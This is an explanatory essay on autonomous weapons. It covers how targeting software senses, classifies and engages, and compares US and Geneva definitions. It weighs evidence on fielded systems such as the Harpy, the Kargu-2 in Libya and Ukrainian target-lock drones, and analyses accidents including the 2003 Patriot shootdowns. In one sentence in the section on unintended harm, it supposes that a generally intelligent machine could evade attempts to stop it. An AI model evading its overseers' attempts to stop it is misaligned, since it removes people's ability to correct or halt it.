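# The risks of networked autonomous weapons that have no sentience or general intelligence

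## What makes a weapon autonomous, learned or networked?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies and selects targets and uses force against them without further human intervention. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) includes landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar stations, and armies have owned weapons like these for decades. A newer example is the small attack drone with a camera and image-recognition software. Governments have argued over rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. One concern is that whoever activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to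 regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

People who talk about "AI weapons" often have several properties in mind at once. A weapon is autonomous if no human acts between its activation and its attack. It is learned if engineers fitted its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. It is networked if it exchanges signals or files with other machines or people, whether in flight or long before. A weapon can have any one of these properties without the other two.

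### From sensing to engagement

An infantry unit might launch a small propeller drone against enemy armoured vehicles. The drone would carry a camera, a computer chip and a warhead, and circle over a square of farmland five kilometres on each side.

The camera turns light into numbers, which is the sensing step. A single high-definition frame is a grid of about two million points with three colour values each, and the camera delivers perhaps thirty frames a second. There are no tanks or tractors in the computer's memory yet, only brightness values. A detection program then marks the regions of the frame where some object stands out from the background. Classification gives each marked region a score for every category the program has: 0.91 for "armoured vehicle", say, 0.06 for "lorry" and 0.03 for "tractor". (A score of 0.91 need not mean that the program is right 91 times in 100; engineers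 have to measure that separately. Many image-recognition programs also do detection and classification in one pass, so the border between them is partly a convenience.)

During selection, the software compares the results with the target profile, the set of sensor readings or features that the weapon treats as a target. For this drone, the profile might be a score above 0.85 for "armoured vehicle", a position inside the square, and less than forty minutes since launch. If two regions match, another rule picks one, perhaps the nearer. During engagement, terminal guidance software steers the drone at the chosen region for the last stretch of the flight, and the warhead explodes.

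A person can step in at several of these points. The operator might watch the video and tap on one vehicle, leaving only the final dive to software. The drone might instead propose a vehicle and wait for the operator's approval, or attack unless the operator presses an abort button. It might also fly with its radio off, so that no one can intervene. The drone can use the same camera, image program and warhead in all four cases.

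Even when a weapon operates with its radio off, people have already set its target profile, search area and time limit. Under the position reached so far in Geneva, those choices do not amount to human selection of the target. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works on lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW, provisionally agreed in December 2025 that a weapon still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

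### Definitions of autonomy

The most widely quoted definitions come from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, the system can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. This category includes operator-supervised systems, which can engage targets without an operator's approval but allow the operator to intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify potential targets by itself, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and home in on the target.

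The classification depends largely on the phrase "specific target group", which covers a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. The imagined drone is therefore semi-autonomous if the unit sends it against the six vehicles now standing at the bridge, and autonomous if the unit sends it against any armoured vehicle in the square. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a commentary on the White House-ordered review of the directive, describes a case in between. A swarm takes off against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may search for them one by one, and the longer it searches, the less the operator's original choice determines which vehicle is hit.

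The Geneva wording is newer, from a report that the GGE adopted on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The agreed characterisation, which Lundgren and Wood quote, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of" identifying a target, selecting it and using force against it with fatal results, without the operator intervening. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained for the record how to read this. According to an automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript, he told delegates that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, that the system's design purpose is irrelevant, and that the group had considered wording about design purpose but not adopted it. His position on target groups was close to the American one. He said that a formation the attackers have picked out themselves counts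 as a human selection, while a class of objects from which the system picks does not.

The two approaches can classify the same drone differently. According to Just Security, the Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission, from recognising a target to striking it. Anduril has marketed them with an operator who supervises and may intervene, but in a 2023 interview its chief executive described a stricter practice, in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous under the American definition, because it is intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. On the chair's reading of the Geneva text, it is still a lethal autonomous weapon system, because it could carry out the mission without an operator.

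The contrast is not quite that sharp, because the US glossary also uses the word "can" in its definition of an autonomous system. A weapon like the Altius therefore arguably fits two American categories at once. The Department of Defense deals with this overlap elsewhere in the directive, where it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from its special senior review only if they have no mode intended to operate autonomously. The Geneva test is also unclear when the approval step is a line of code and not an order to the operator. The chair's statement leaves open whether a drone is "capable" of attacking alone if one software change would let it. This situation could easily arise with weapons whose behaviour is mostly determined by software.

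Lundgren and Wood call this family of definitions the "standard view" and find it too broad to be of much use by itself. It requires only the ability to select and engage targets, so a chatbot that picks people online and sends them propaganda might qualify, at least if posting a message counts as engagement. They also object to the Geneva wording on loss of life, because an interceptor built to hit missiles can kill people when the debris falls on a town. Older weapons are also hard to classify. The US directive does not apply to mines, but Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations, quoted by AFP in Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, calls an anti-personnel mine autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. France has a category of "partially autonomous" weapons, which it permits.

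Other definitions require much more. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and wanted none. It has since softened the definition. Lundgren and Wood object that the wording appears to serve a political aim, and they seem right. A rule limited to weapons that understand would also fail to cover the imagined drone or a landmine, since neither understands anything.

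Lundgren and Wood are less convincing about the 2022 definition by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, in which an autonomous weapon is an artificial agent able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal. Lundgren and Wood take this to mean a weapon that alters itself in the field, which nobody could test properly and which would therefore be unlawful by definition. But a program changes its internal state whenever it updates a counter, and in the definition they quote, the weapon "may also" be able to change its own rules, but need not be.

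### Learning

In the imagined drone, the classification step is the obvious place for learning. A programmer could write a rule by hand that treats any warm object between five and nine metres long, moving at less than seventy kilometres an hour, as an armoured vehicle. Anyone can read such a rule and find faults in it, such as the fact that some combine harvesters would meet it. Alternatively, a computer could extract the pattern from examples. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe this shift from handwritten rules to learned patterns in military decision-support systems, software that proposes options or targets to people who then decide. Early versions, from the 1970s on, relied on intricate decision trees; more recently, developers have trained such systems on large volumes of data.

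The usual method for recognising objects is supervised learning. People collect, say, 200,000 aerial photographs and label each one "armoured vehicle", "lorry" or "neither". The program is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. It takes a photograph and produces scores. A second formula, the loss, measures how far the scores are from the label, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the loss smaller. It repeats this over the whole collection, many times, to bring down the average

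(1/N) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

where xᵢ is the i-th photograph, yᵢ its label, w the weights, f the program and N the number of photographs. Those symbols are all that the training works on. Whether a person in the picture is a civilian, or a soldier trying to surrender, has no place in the sum unless someone has put it into the labels.

Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The program acts, usually in a simulator, and a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward. For the drone, the reward might be plus 100 for striking a target vehicle, minus 50 for hitting a tree and minus 1 for each second in the air. Training makes the actions that led to a high total more likely. After millions of simulated flights, the drone may be very good at flying low between trees, even though nobody wrote instructions for doing so.

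Either method can produce a learned policy, a mapping from sensor input to action that engineers fit to data or develop through trial and error. With supervised learning, they would train the policy on recordings of human pilots, and the "label" for each camera frame would be the pilot's control input at that moment.

A learned weapon need not keep learning once it is in use. Engineers can freeze the weights before they load them, so that every drone in the series runs on the same weights throughout its service. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that kept adjusting its weights on the battlefield could almost certainly not undergo the testing that armies need to do before they field it. The GGE on LAWS included in its December 2025 draft a measure to stop systems from significantly changing their own mission parameters, "including through real-time machine learning".

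Autonomy does not depend on machine learning. According to Just Security, the Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack radar transmitters in the early 1990s, long before today's image-recognition networks. It therefore arguably meets the US definition of an autonomous weapon. A simple pressure mine doesn't even have a computer. But a learned classifier that only draws boxes on an operator's screen does not make a weapon autonomous.

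### Sentience and general intelligence

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences, such as pain or pleasure. General intelligence is a separate property, competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. A mouse very probably feels pain, though it cannot do long division or plan a supply route. It is harder to be sure that something could have general intelligence without sentience. A program could draft contracts, write code and plan journeys, but nobody could tell from its results alone whether it felt anything.

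The drone over the farmland needs neither sentience nor general intelligence. Its chip multiplies pixel values by weights, compares a score with 0.85 and adjusts the control surfaces. If engineers trained the drone by reinforcement, the "reward" was a number in a simulator, not a feeling of pleasure. The definition of artificial intelligence that Wood and colleagues adopt from the philosopher Luciano Floridi does not require sentience or general intelligence either. It describes an engineered system that can generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that humans have defined, learn from data, improve its own behaviour and influence its surroundings.

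### Connection

The most familiar connection is the data link between a weapon and its operators, other weapons or remote computers. A drone sends video over the link and receives commands. If the enemy jams the link, the drone may turn back, circle or carry on, depending on its design. Carrying on does not necessarily make it autonomous. Just Security notes that earlier versions of AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a munition that loiters over an area before it dives, could pursue a target after losing contact, but only a target already selected, and that human operators still did most of the piloting.

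Drones can also exchange data with each other. Anduril's Lattice software coordinates groups of Altius drones under a single operator, and such links can allow one drone to target what another has detected.

A cheap drone with a weak chip might send its images to a larger, distant computer, which returns a classification or even a selected target. The choice of what to attack then happens far from the warhead, and it is no longer obvious which machine is "the weapon". The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, which is broad enough to cover the drone and the distant computer as one system. According to Just Security, definitions that consider only the individual weapon are likely to come under pressure as weapons become parts of larger networks of platforms.

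Some connections exist only on the ground, where technicians load software updates by cable or radio. A new set of weights can change what a drone attacks without changing its appearance. The internet can also supply training data for a weapon that never goes online. These data may be scraped, meaning that a program automatically collects images, video or text from the internet, usually without anyone checking each item. Clearview AI built its facial-recognition system from scraped data. Wood and colleagues report that the company claimed to hold ten billion images of faces, including two billion from Russian social media, and offered its service to Ukraine.

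It also matters whose network the weapon uses. A drone depends on the public internet if, for instance, its operator steers it over an ordinary mobile data connection, or if it sends images to a rented cloud server through equipment shared with the public. A closed military network is supposed to let only devices and people enrolled by the armed forces exchange data. The military may separate this network physically, with its own radios and cables, or by encrypting data sent over rented satellite capacity. American policy already covers some networked autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense exempts from its senior review certain operator-supervised systems that defend an installation from another location, over a network.

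A closed network limits who can join, but an enemy can still jam its radio links, and the weapons on it may use models trained on data from the open internet. For example, engineers might download a million photographs from the web, train a drone's classifier on them in an office, then carry the weights to the base on a hard drive and load them onto a drone that uses a closed network.

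## What do autonomous weapons in use today decide for themselves?

Weapons already in service cover about the same range as the versions of the imagined farmland drone, from one whose operator taps on a vehicle to one that flies with its radio off. Some guns shoot down incoming missiles while a crew watches, and some drones, if their makers and users are right, search for targets without anyone watching. Here, "decide" means only that the software's output settles something and no person does. There is less public evidence about weapons whose software decides more. How the older weapons work is fairly well known, but nearly every claim about a drone that picked its own victim comes from a manufacturer, a party to the war or an anonymous source.

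### Guns and interceptors under supervision

Many warships carry a fast-firing gun with its own radar as a last defence against missiles. Its computer tracks whatever approaches, works out from speed and course which objects threaten the ship, and can open fire by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. A missile flying at 300 metres per second that first appears on radar three kilometres away arrives ten seconds later, and if several come at once, nobody has time to check and approve each shot. The crew therefore decides when the gun may fire by itself, and can switch it off, while the computer selects which objects to shoot at and when.

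*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war by Petra Rešlová, reprints a statement that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) made to the GGE in August 2021. The ICRC said that armed forces then used autonomous weapons mostly against certain kinds of military object, for limited periods, in restricted areas without civilians, and under close human supervision. A ship's gun fits that description well. But the statement summarises practice and describes no individual engagement, and news that a ship has shot down a missile does not reveal whether a sailor or the computer fired. Supervision does not rule out mistakes either, since air-defence crews have shot down friendly aircraft. The ICRC also warned of military interest in using such weapons against more kinds of target, over larger areas, for longer, and in towns.

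### Munitions that seek radar

The Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed in the 1980s, attacks air-defence radars. According to James Vincent's 2021 article for The Verge, a crew launches it from the ground towards an area, where it can circle for up to nine hours. It scans for radar emissions and dives onto any radar it finds. The long flight time matters because troops often turn their radars off to avoid revealing where they are.

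The people who launch a Harpy choose where and when to send it, but they need not know where a radar is, or even whether the area contains one. The munition selects which radar to hit, and when. Its maker calls it "an autonomous weapon for all weather", and that claim is easier to believe than most because the weapon can detect a radar by its signal, without interpreting camera images. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, told Vincent that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, but that a camera-based targeting system might mistake the child for a soldier. Vincent's account covers the Harpy's design but no dated strike, so it is evidence only of what the weapon can do.

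### Drones that finish an attack

In Ukraine, the most common form of onboard autonomy begins after a person has chosen the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th regiment of unmanned systems, described it to Business Insider in August 2026, in an interview relayed by El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and software then follows the marked object from frame to frame and corrects the drone's course. If the link breaks, the drone continues towards the same object. Ukrainian operators call this "target lock", and Zhluktenko finds it "quite useful" because they often lose the signal shortly before impact.

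Russian jamming is the main reason drones lose contact with their operators, but not the only one. The Hornet, a strike drone made by Perennial Autonomy, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal, and its antenna can lose the satellite in a steep dive. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module called the TFL-1 that fits several drone models, so a unit can add target lock to drones it already has. According to Zhluktenko, some systems can also navigate autonomously by comparing the camera picture with stored maps.

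During target lock, the software works out where the marked object is in each new frame and how to steer at it. The American directive counts this as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. But the situation can change after that, and once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a soldier beside the vehicle raises his hands. The tracking can also slip from a lorry to the car next to it, so that the drone hits something nobody chose.

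The best-known case is Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, when Ukraine smuggled drones in lorries close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that, according to Ukraine, drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a pre-planned route, and their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. El HuffPost says simply that the drones continued towards their targets. Ukraine's public account is compatible with either a person or the software making the final choice of target. If an operator or planner had marked a particular bomber, this was terminal guidance. If the warhead would have detonated at whichever aircraft the software recognised at the end of the route, the software made the final choice, though only among aircraft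 parked on a military airfield.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. It became famous in 2021 as perhaps the first machine to hunt people by itself. That reputation comes from two sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), in a part that was mainly about breaches of the arms embargo.

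The panel described a 2020 offensive by forces of the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord against Khalifa Haftar's troops. It wrote that combat drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It described the autonomous weapons as "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

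The panel did not say where any Kargu-2 strike took place, or how many strikes or deaths there were. In the report, 27 March 2020 is the day the Libyan prime minister announced the offensive. The convoys were pursued at some point after that, although later accounts date the attack to March. Because the panel listed the weapons with "or" between them, it is unclear which weapon hit which convoy. The drones may also have had a data link to an operator, even if they did not require one.

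Some beliefs about the case come from misreadings of the report. Vincent writes, in an otherwise careful article, that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" from the drone attacks. In the report, that phrase refers to losses of the Pantsir S-1, a lorry-mounted air-defence system mentioned just before it. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* traces the Kargu-2 claim to a footnote with a single confidential source, but that footnote belongs to a sentence about the jamming of Haftar's own drones. No footnote supports the sentences on the Kargu-2, and the annex on the weapon is an infographic. A general note to the whole passage lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two published analyses, the panel's own work and social media commentary, but doesn't match any of them to this claim.

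Turkey and the manufacturer, STM, denied the story. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, insisted that an operator presses a button, according to the EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the Turkish armed forces had an unambiguous procedure for the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), anonymous Turkish military sources confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but said that the drones were autonomous only on the way to the target area, where operators on the ground took over and decided whether to strike.

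These denials deserve some suspicion, because the panel had found Turkey in breach of the embargo and STM was trying to sell the drone. But they are consistent with STM's advertising, which describes both a manual mode and an autonomous mode that needs no link. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said the question was simply whether one Kargu-2 operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. He thought the UN report "heavily implies" an attack using machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London was more sceptical, noting that the same fighting also involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

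It is also uncertain how much the autonomous mode can do. According to *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the drone would meet most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon if it can tell many kinds of target apart, even by facial features as the manufacturer claims. It would be more like a heat-seeking missile if it can only lock onto something in its camera image and follow it. UNIDIR guessed that the drone's ability lay between the two, with some capacity to distinguish people from cars.

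The UN report is decent evidence that Kargu-2s were used in the fighting in Libya, which even the Turkish sources accept, but weak evidence that any of them selected a human target. Whether one did would not affect the weapon's classification on the GGE chair's reading of the Geneva text, because a weapon only has to be capable of an unaided attack, but it does affect whether Libya can be cited as the first time a machine chose whom to kill.

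### Searching drones in Ukraine

The evidence from 2026 has some of the same gaps. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with a drone called the V2U. Some pages later, it states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine", which appears to contradict the earlier claim.

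The two can be at least partly reconciled. Bondar and Mande use "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a commander gives the drone a goal and the drone plans the route, navigates without satellite positioning, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike. That is far more than the definitions in Washington and Geneva require. The Harpy, for example, selects which radar to attack but plans nothing. The V2U could therefore lack end-to-end autonomy and still be an autonomous weapon. But Bondar and Mande describe no V2U strike and do not explain how the drone recognises a target, so their paper is better evidence that the weapon exists than of how it behaves.

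*Without GPS and constant communication*, a September 2026 article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, quotes an expert who thinks it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons. He then describes an operator who guides a drone to the target area, after which the drone "begins searching for and identifying it independently" even if contact is lost. If the drone is searching for a particular lorry that the operator saw a minute ago, a person selected the target. But if the drone can choose any military lorry, it fits the Geneva definition, even though the expert would not call it fully autonomous. He objects to going further because an error could build up over a 200-kilometre flight without supervision, and the drone could become a danger to civilians or its own side.

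Other sources contradict the claims of autonomy and say outright that people remain in control. An NPR report from the Geneva talks in November 2026, WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, says that humans still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. Zhluktenko said that all systems now deployed on the battlefield he knows keep a human in the loop to a significant degree. Bondar and Mande's description of daily operations supports these statements. They report that a typical strike with a single small drone takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack.

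This is probably true of most attacks, but the evidence doesn't rule out exceptions. NPR gives no source for its statement, Zhluktenko speaks for one side, and "significant" human involvement might mean that a person approves each target or only chooses the search area.

Headlines are a poor guide to what a weapon decides for itself. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) announces the "World's First AI-Controlled UGV Mission" (a UGV is an uncrewed ground vehicle), but the Ukrainian brigade tested a navigation system in December 2026. It let the robot drive itself, which has no bearing on who chooses a target. The title of Vasyl Martyshchenko's article for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, means "Found it, hit it. Already without an operator". The man quoted beneath it praises software that spots a target a kilometre away, before he can see it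 himself, and homes in on it with a little square. Someone watching that square on a screen may well still decide whether to strike.

### Swarms

A swarm here means a group of drones that divide the work among themselves. If one crashes, another takes over its target without anyone ordering it to. Fifty drones flown by fifty pilots are not a swarm in this sense, though they can look like one from the ground.

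STM, which makes the Kargu-2, claims that up to twenty of the drones can operate together, but the Turkish sources who confirmed the drone's use in Libya did not tell Al-Monitor of any swarm attack there. Bondar and Mande describe Russian and Ukrainian strike packages with a pilot for each drone. Ukraine does have Delta, battlefield software that began in 2016 as volunteers' digital map. It combines reports and video from many sources, keeps drones out of each other's way, and lets people coordinate very large numbers of them. CSIS expects decisions about killing to move into software of this kind, but places software control of the full sequence from detection to attack in the future. According to UNIAN, Ukraine hopes autonomy will eventually let one operator control many systems. None of these sources documents an attack in which the drones divided the targets among themselves.

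### Wreckage and video

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told Vincent. The difference lies in the software and its settings, and an investigator would find a camera, a processor and a radio in the wreckage either way. The radio shows only that someone could have steered the drone. A wreck with no radio would be more informative, but even that drone might have flown to fixed coordinates that a person entered before launch. Memory chips could help if they survive the explosion and the investigator can read them. UNIDIR cautions that even examining the inside of a weapon will not always make its abilities clear.

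Video is no better as evidence of what a weapon decided for itself. It mostly comes from the side that carried out the attack, which chooses what to publish. A coloured box around a vehicle may mean that the software found it or that the operator tapped on it. If the picture breaks up just before impact, the link probably failed, but an operator may have marked the target half a minute earlier. Witnesses on the ground see only the drone approaching, so they can't tell whether an operator or the software chose the target.

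Settling such a case would require a timestamped record of the attack, including the mission settings, the software version, the commands the drone received and the moment it fixed on its target. The attacker holds these records and has little reason to release them. Wood and colleagues, who sorted military AI systems by type, concede that secrecy leaves them with "educated guesswork" for some systems. Statements from interested parties are not a reliable substitute, because their incentives conflict. UNIDIR observed that a contractor may exaggerate a product's intelligence in its brochure, while a user accused of an unlawful attack may insist that a human was in the loop, and STM has been in both positions with the same drone.

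### Deaths from drones and deaths from autonomous selection

Bondar and Mande report that drones fly roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and in October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities, compared with 222 missiles. These figures don't measure deaths or show who or what chose the targets. A basic Shahed flies to coordinates that people loaded before take-off. If it kills a family in a block of flats, either the people who loaded the coordinates chose that building or the drone missed, so the drone did not select the family as a target.

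In some of the most frightening reports, a person chose or approved the target. Ukrainian civilians have told of drones that "hunted" them on the way to the shops or to school, according to WGCU, which also states that humans controlled the drones remotely. A pilot who follows a shopper through a camera has selected that person himself. In a death after target lock, a person chose the target and software steered the weapon for the final seconds. In Gaza, strikes killed people whom Israel's Lavender software had proposed as targets, but an officer looked at each proposal before the attack, however briefly.

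None of these sources gives a count of deaths in which the weapon itself selected the victim. The UN panel established no such death in Libya, and Bondar and Mande report none from the V2U. If landmines are included, as some definitions allow, the number would be many thousands over the decades. This evidence includes no confirmed deaths of this kind from drones that recognise targets by camera, but an autonomous attack leaves the same traces as a piloted one, so some could have happened without anyone outside the units involved knowing.

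## How can a weapon do unintended harm without feelings or general intelligence?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a drone with a camera chose its own victim, so the evidence on accidents has to come from older weapons. Official inquiries have examined several of these accidents in detail. The argument they bear on is short:

1. A weapon has the means to kill.
2. It acts on a rule, which engineers have either written by hand or fitted to data.
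3. In some situations, the rule picks out something that the operators would not want to attack.
4. When one of those situations arises, nothing stops the weapon in time.

A weapon that meets all four conditions will attack the wrong person or object, even though it has no wishes or feelings and understands nothing about war. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system need not be conscious or hostile to be dangerous, because its effects depend on its abilities, the actions people permit it, its users and the safeguards around it. They are discussing a much larger claim, that AI could cause human extinction, and they warn that evidence for one step of such an argument doesn't establish the others.

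The US military calls unintended harm by a weapon an "unintended engagement". In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, the term covers any use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The directive lists possible causes that don't require the weapon to have feelings or general intelligence, including human error, malfunctions, coding errors, jamming and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

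### What each step assumes

The first two steps assume very little. An armed weapon has the means to kill, and an autonomous one acts on its target profile by definition. (Software that only proposes targets has no warhead, so in that case a person has to supply the means.)

A weapon's rule can differ from what its operators want because its sensors measure such things as speed, heat or outline, while operators care whether the people inside a vehicle are enemies who are still fighting. The measurements are usually a fair guide to this, but not always. The mismatch might hardly matter in a narrow enough setting. For example, a ship's gun in mid-ocean that fires at anything approaching at 300 metres per second will rarely meet anything except missiles. Unintended harm is therefore possible, but how common it is depends on how often the measurements are a poor guide where the weapon operates.

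Whether anything stops the weapon depends on the safeguards in place, such as an abort button for the operator or a transponder that identifies a friendly aircraft. These safeguards can fail or work too slowly.

In ordinary accidents, a weapon's lack of intelligence is often part of the problem. A person who knows that the enemy's aircraft have not flown for days, and that a friendly air base is nearby, has good reason to doubt that an object descending towards the base is hostile. A program that compares a few measurements with fixed limits doesn't take these facts into account unless someone has programmed it to. General intelligence would add another danger, because a clever machine could evade attempts to stop it.

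### Landmines

A pressure mine has no computer, feelings or intelligence, but it meets all four conditions. Its explosive charge can kill, and its rule is to explode when the load on its plate exceeds a certain weight. The soldiers who buried it wanted to stop enemy infantry, but a child on the way to fetch water may be heavy enough to set it off. The mine has no radio or abort button, and the soldiers may have left years ago.

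Drones are more dangerous than mines in some respects and less dangerous in others. A mine threatens only people who come close to it, while the drone over the farmland can strike anywhere in its 25 square kilometres. But the drone's battery runs out within hours, while a mine can remain deadly for decades. The drone's target profile is also more selective, since even a mediocre image program can distinguish a tank from a bicycle, while a mine can't distinguish a soldier from a child. Mines show that a weapon needs no intelligence to kill people its users never meant to harm, but because of these differences, their record can't be used to estimate how often drones would do the same.

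### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew's equipment sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and received no reply. The crew had about a minute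 to decide, and they fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

The Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which included the flight profile and the lack of an identification signal, although nobody had intended them to cover it. The criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many different missiles available worldwide. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

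Several safeguards also failed. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the missiles chose their own targets. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

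The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18C, shot down on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the events in *Patriot Wars* (2017). After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion level, intending only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

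The F/A-18 case fits the argument better than the Tornado case because the officer gave an order that caused an attack but had not chosen to attack anything. It is unclear how much of the Tornado launch was automatic. The ministry states that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both losses.

A weapon that rarely misidentifies aircraft can still hit friendly ones in a large share of its attacks if it has few real targets. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights in the 30 days of the campaign but only nine Patriot engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot's two wrongful shootdowns amounted to about one per 20,000 flights, though this figure is rough because many of those flights never came within a Patriot's reach. The same two shootdowns made up 2 of 11 engagements,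 the 18 per cent friendly-fire rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

The inquiries and outside experts disagreed about which failure mattered most. US Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado mainly to the transponder and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Defense Science Board criticised both the whole encrypted identification system, which had performed poorly in many exercises, and Patriot's largely automatic operating procedure. It added that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. In the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the physicist Theodore Postol suspected the way Patriot interpreted identification signals. He also argued that Patriot crews never had a reason to fire at an aeroplane, since Iraq's air force was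 grounded. That is fair for the war as a whole, but the computer had classified the Tornado as a missile, so a rule against shooting at aeroplanes might not have saved it. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses both shootdowns to argue that flaws in how armed forces buy systems and develop software contribute to accidents.

Most of these explanations are compatible. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, and narrower criteria would probably have saved it too.

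### The South African gun accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota told parliament that eight twin-barrelled 35-millimetre guns were firing at ground targets from a row, spaced 20 metres apart (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). The gun at the right-hand end jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired a burst along the row of crews.

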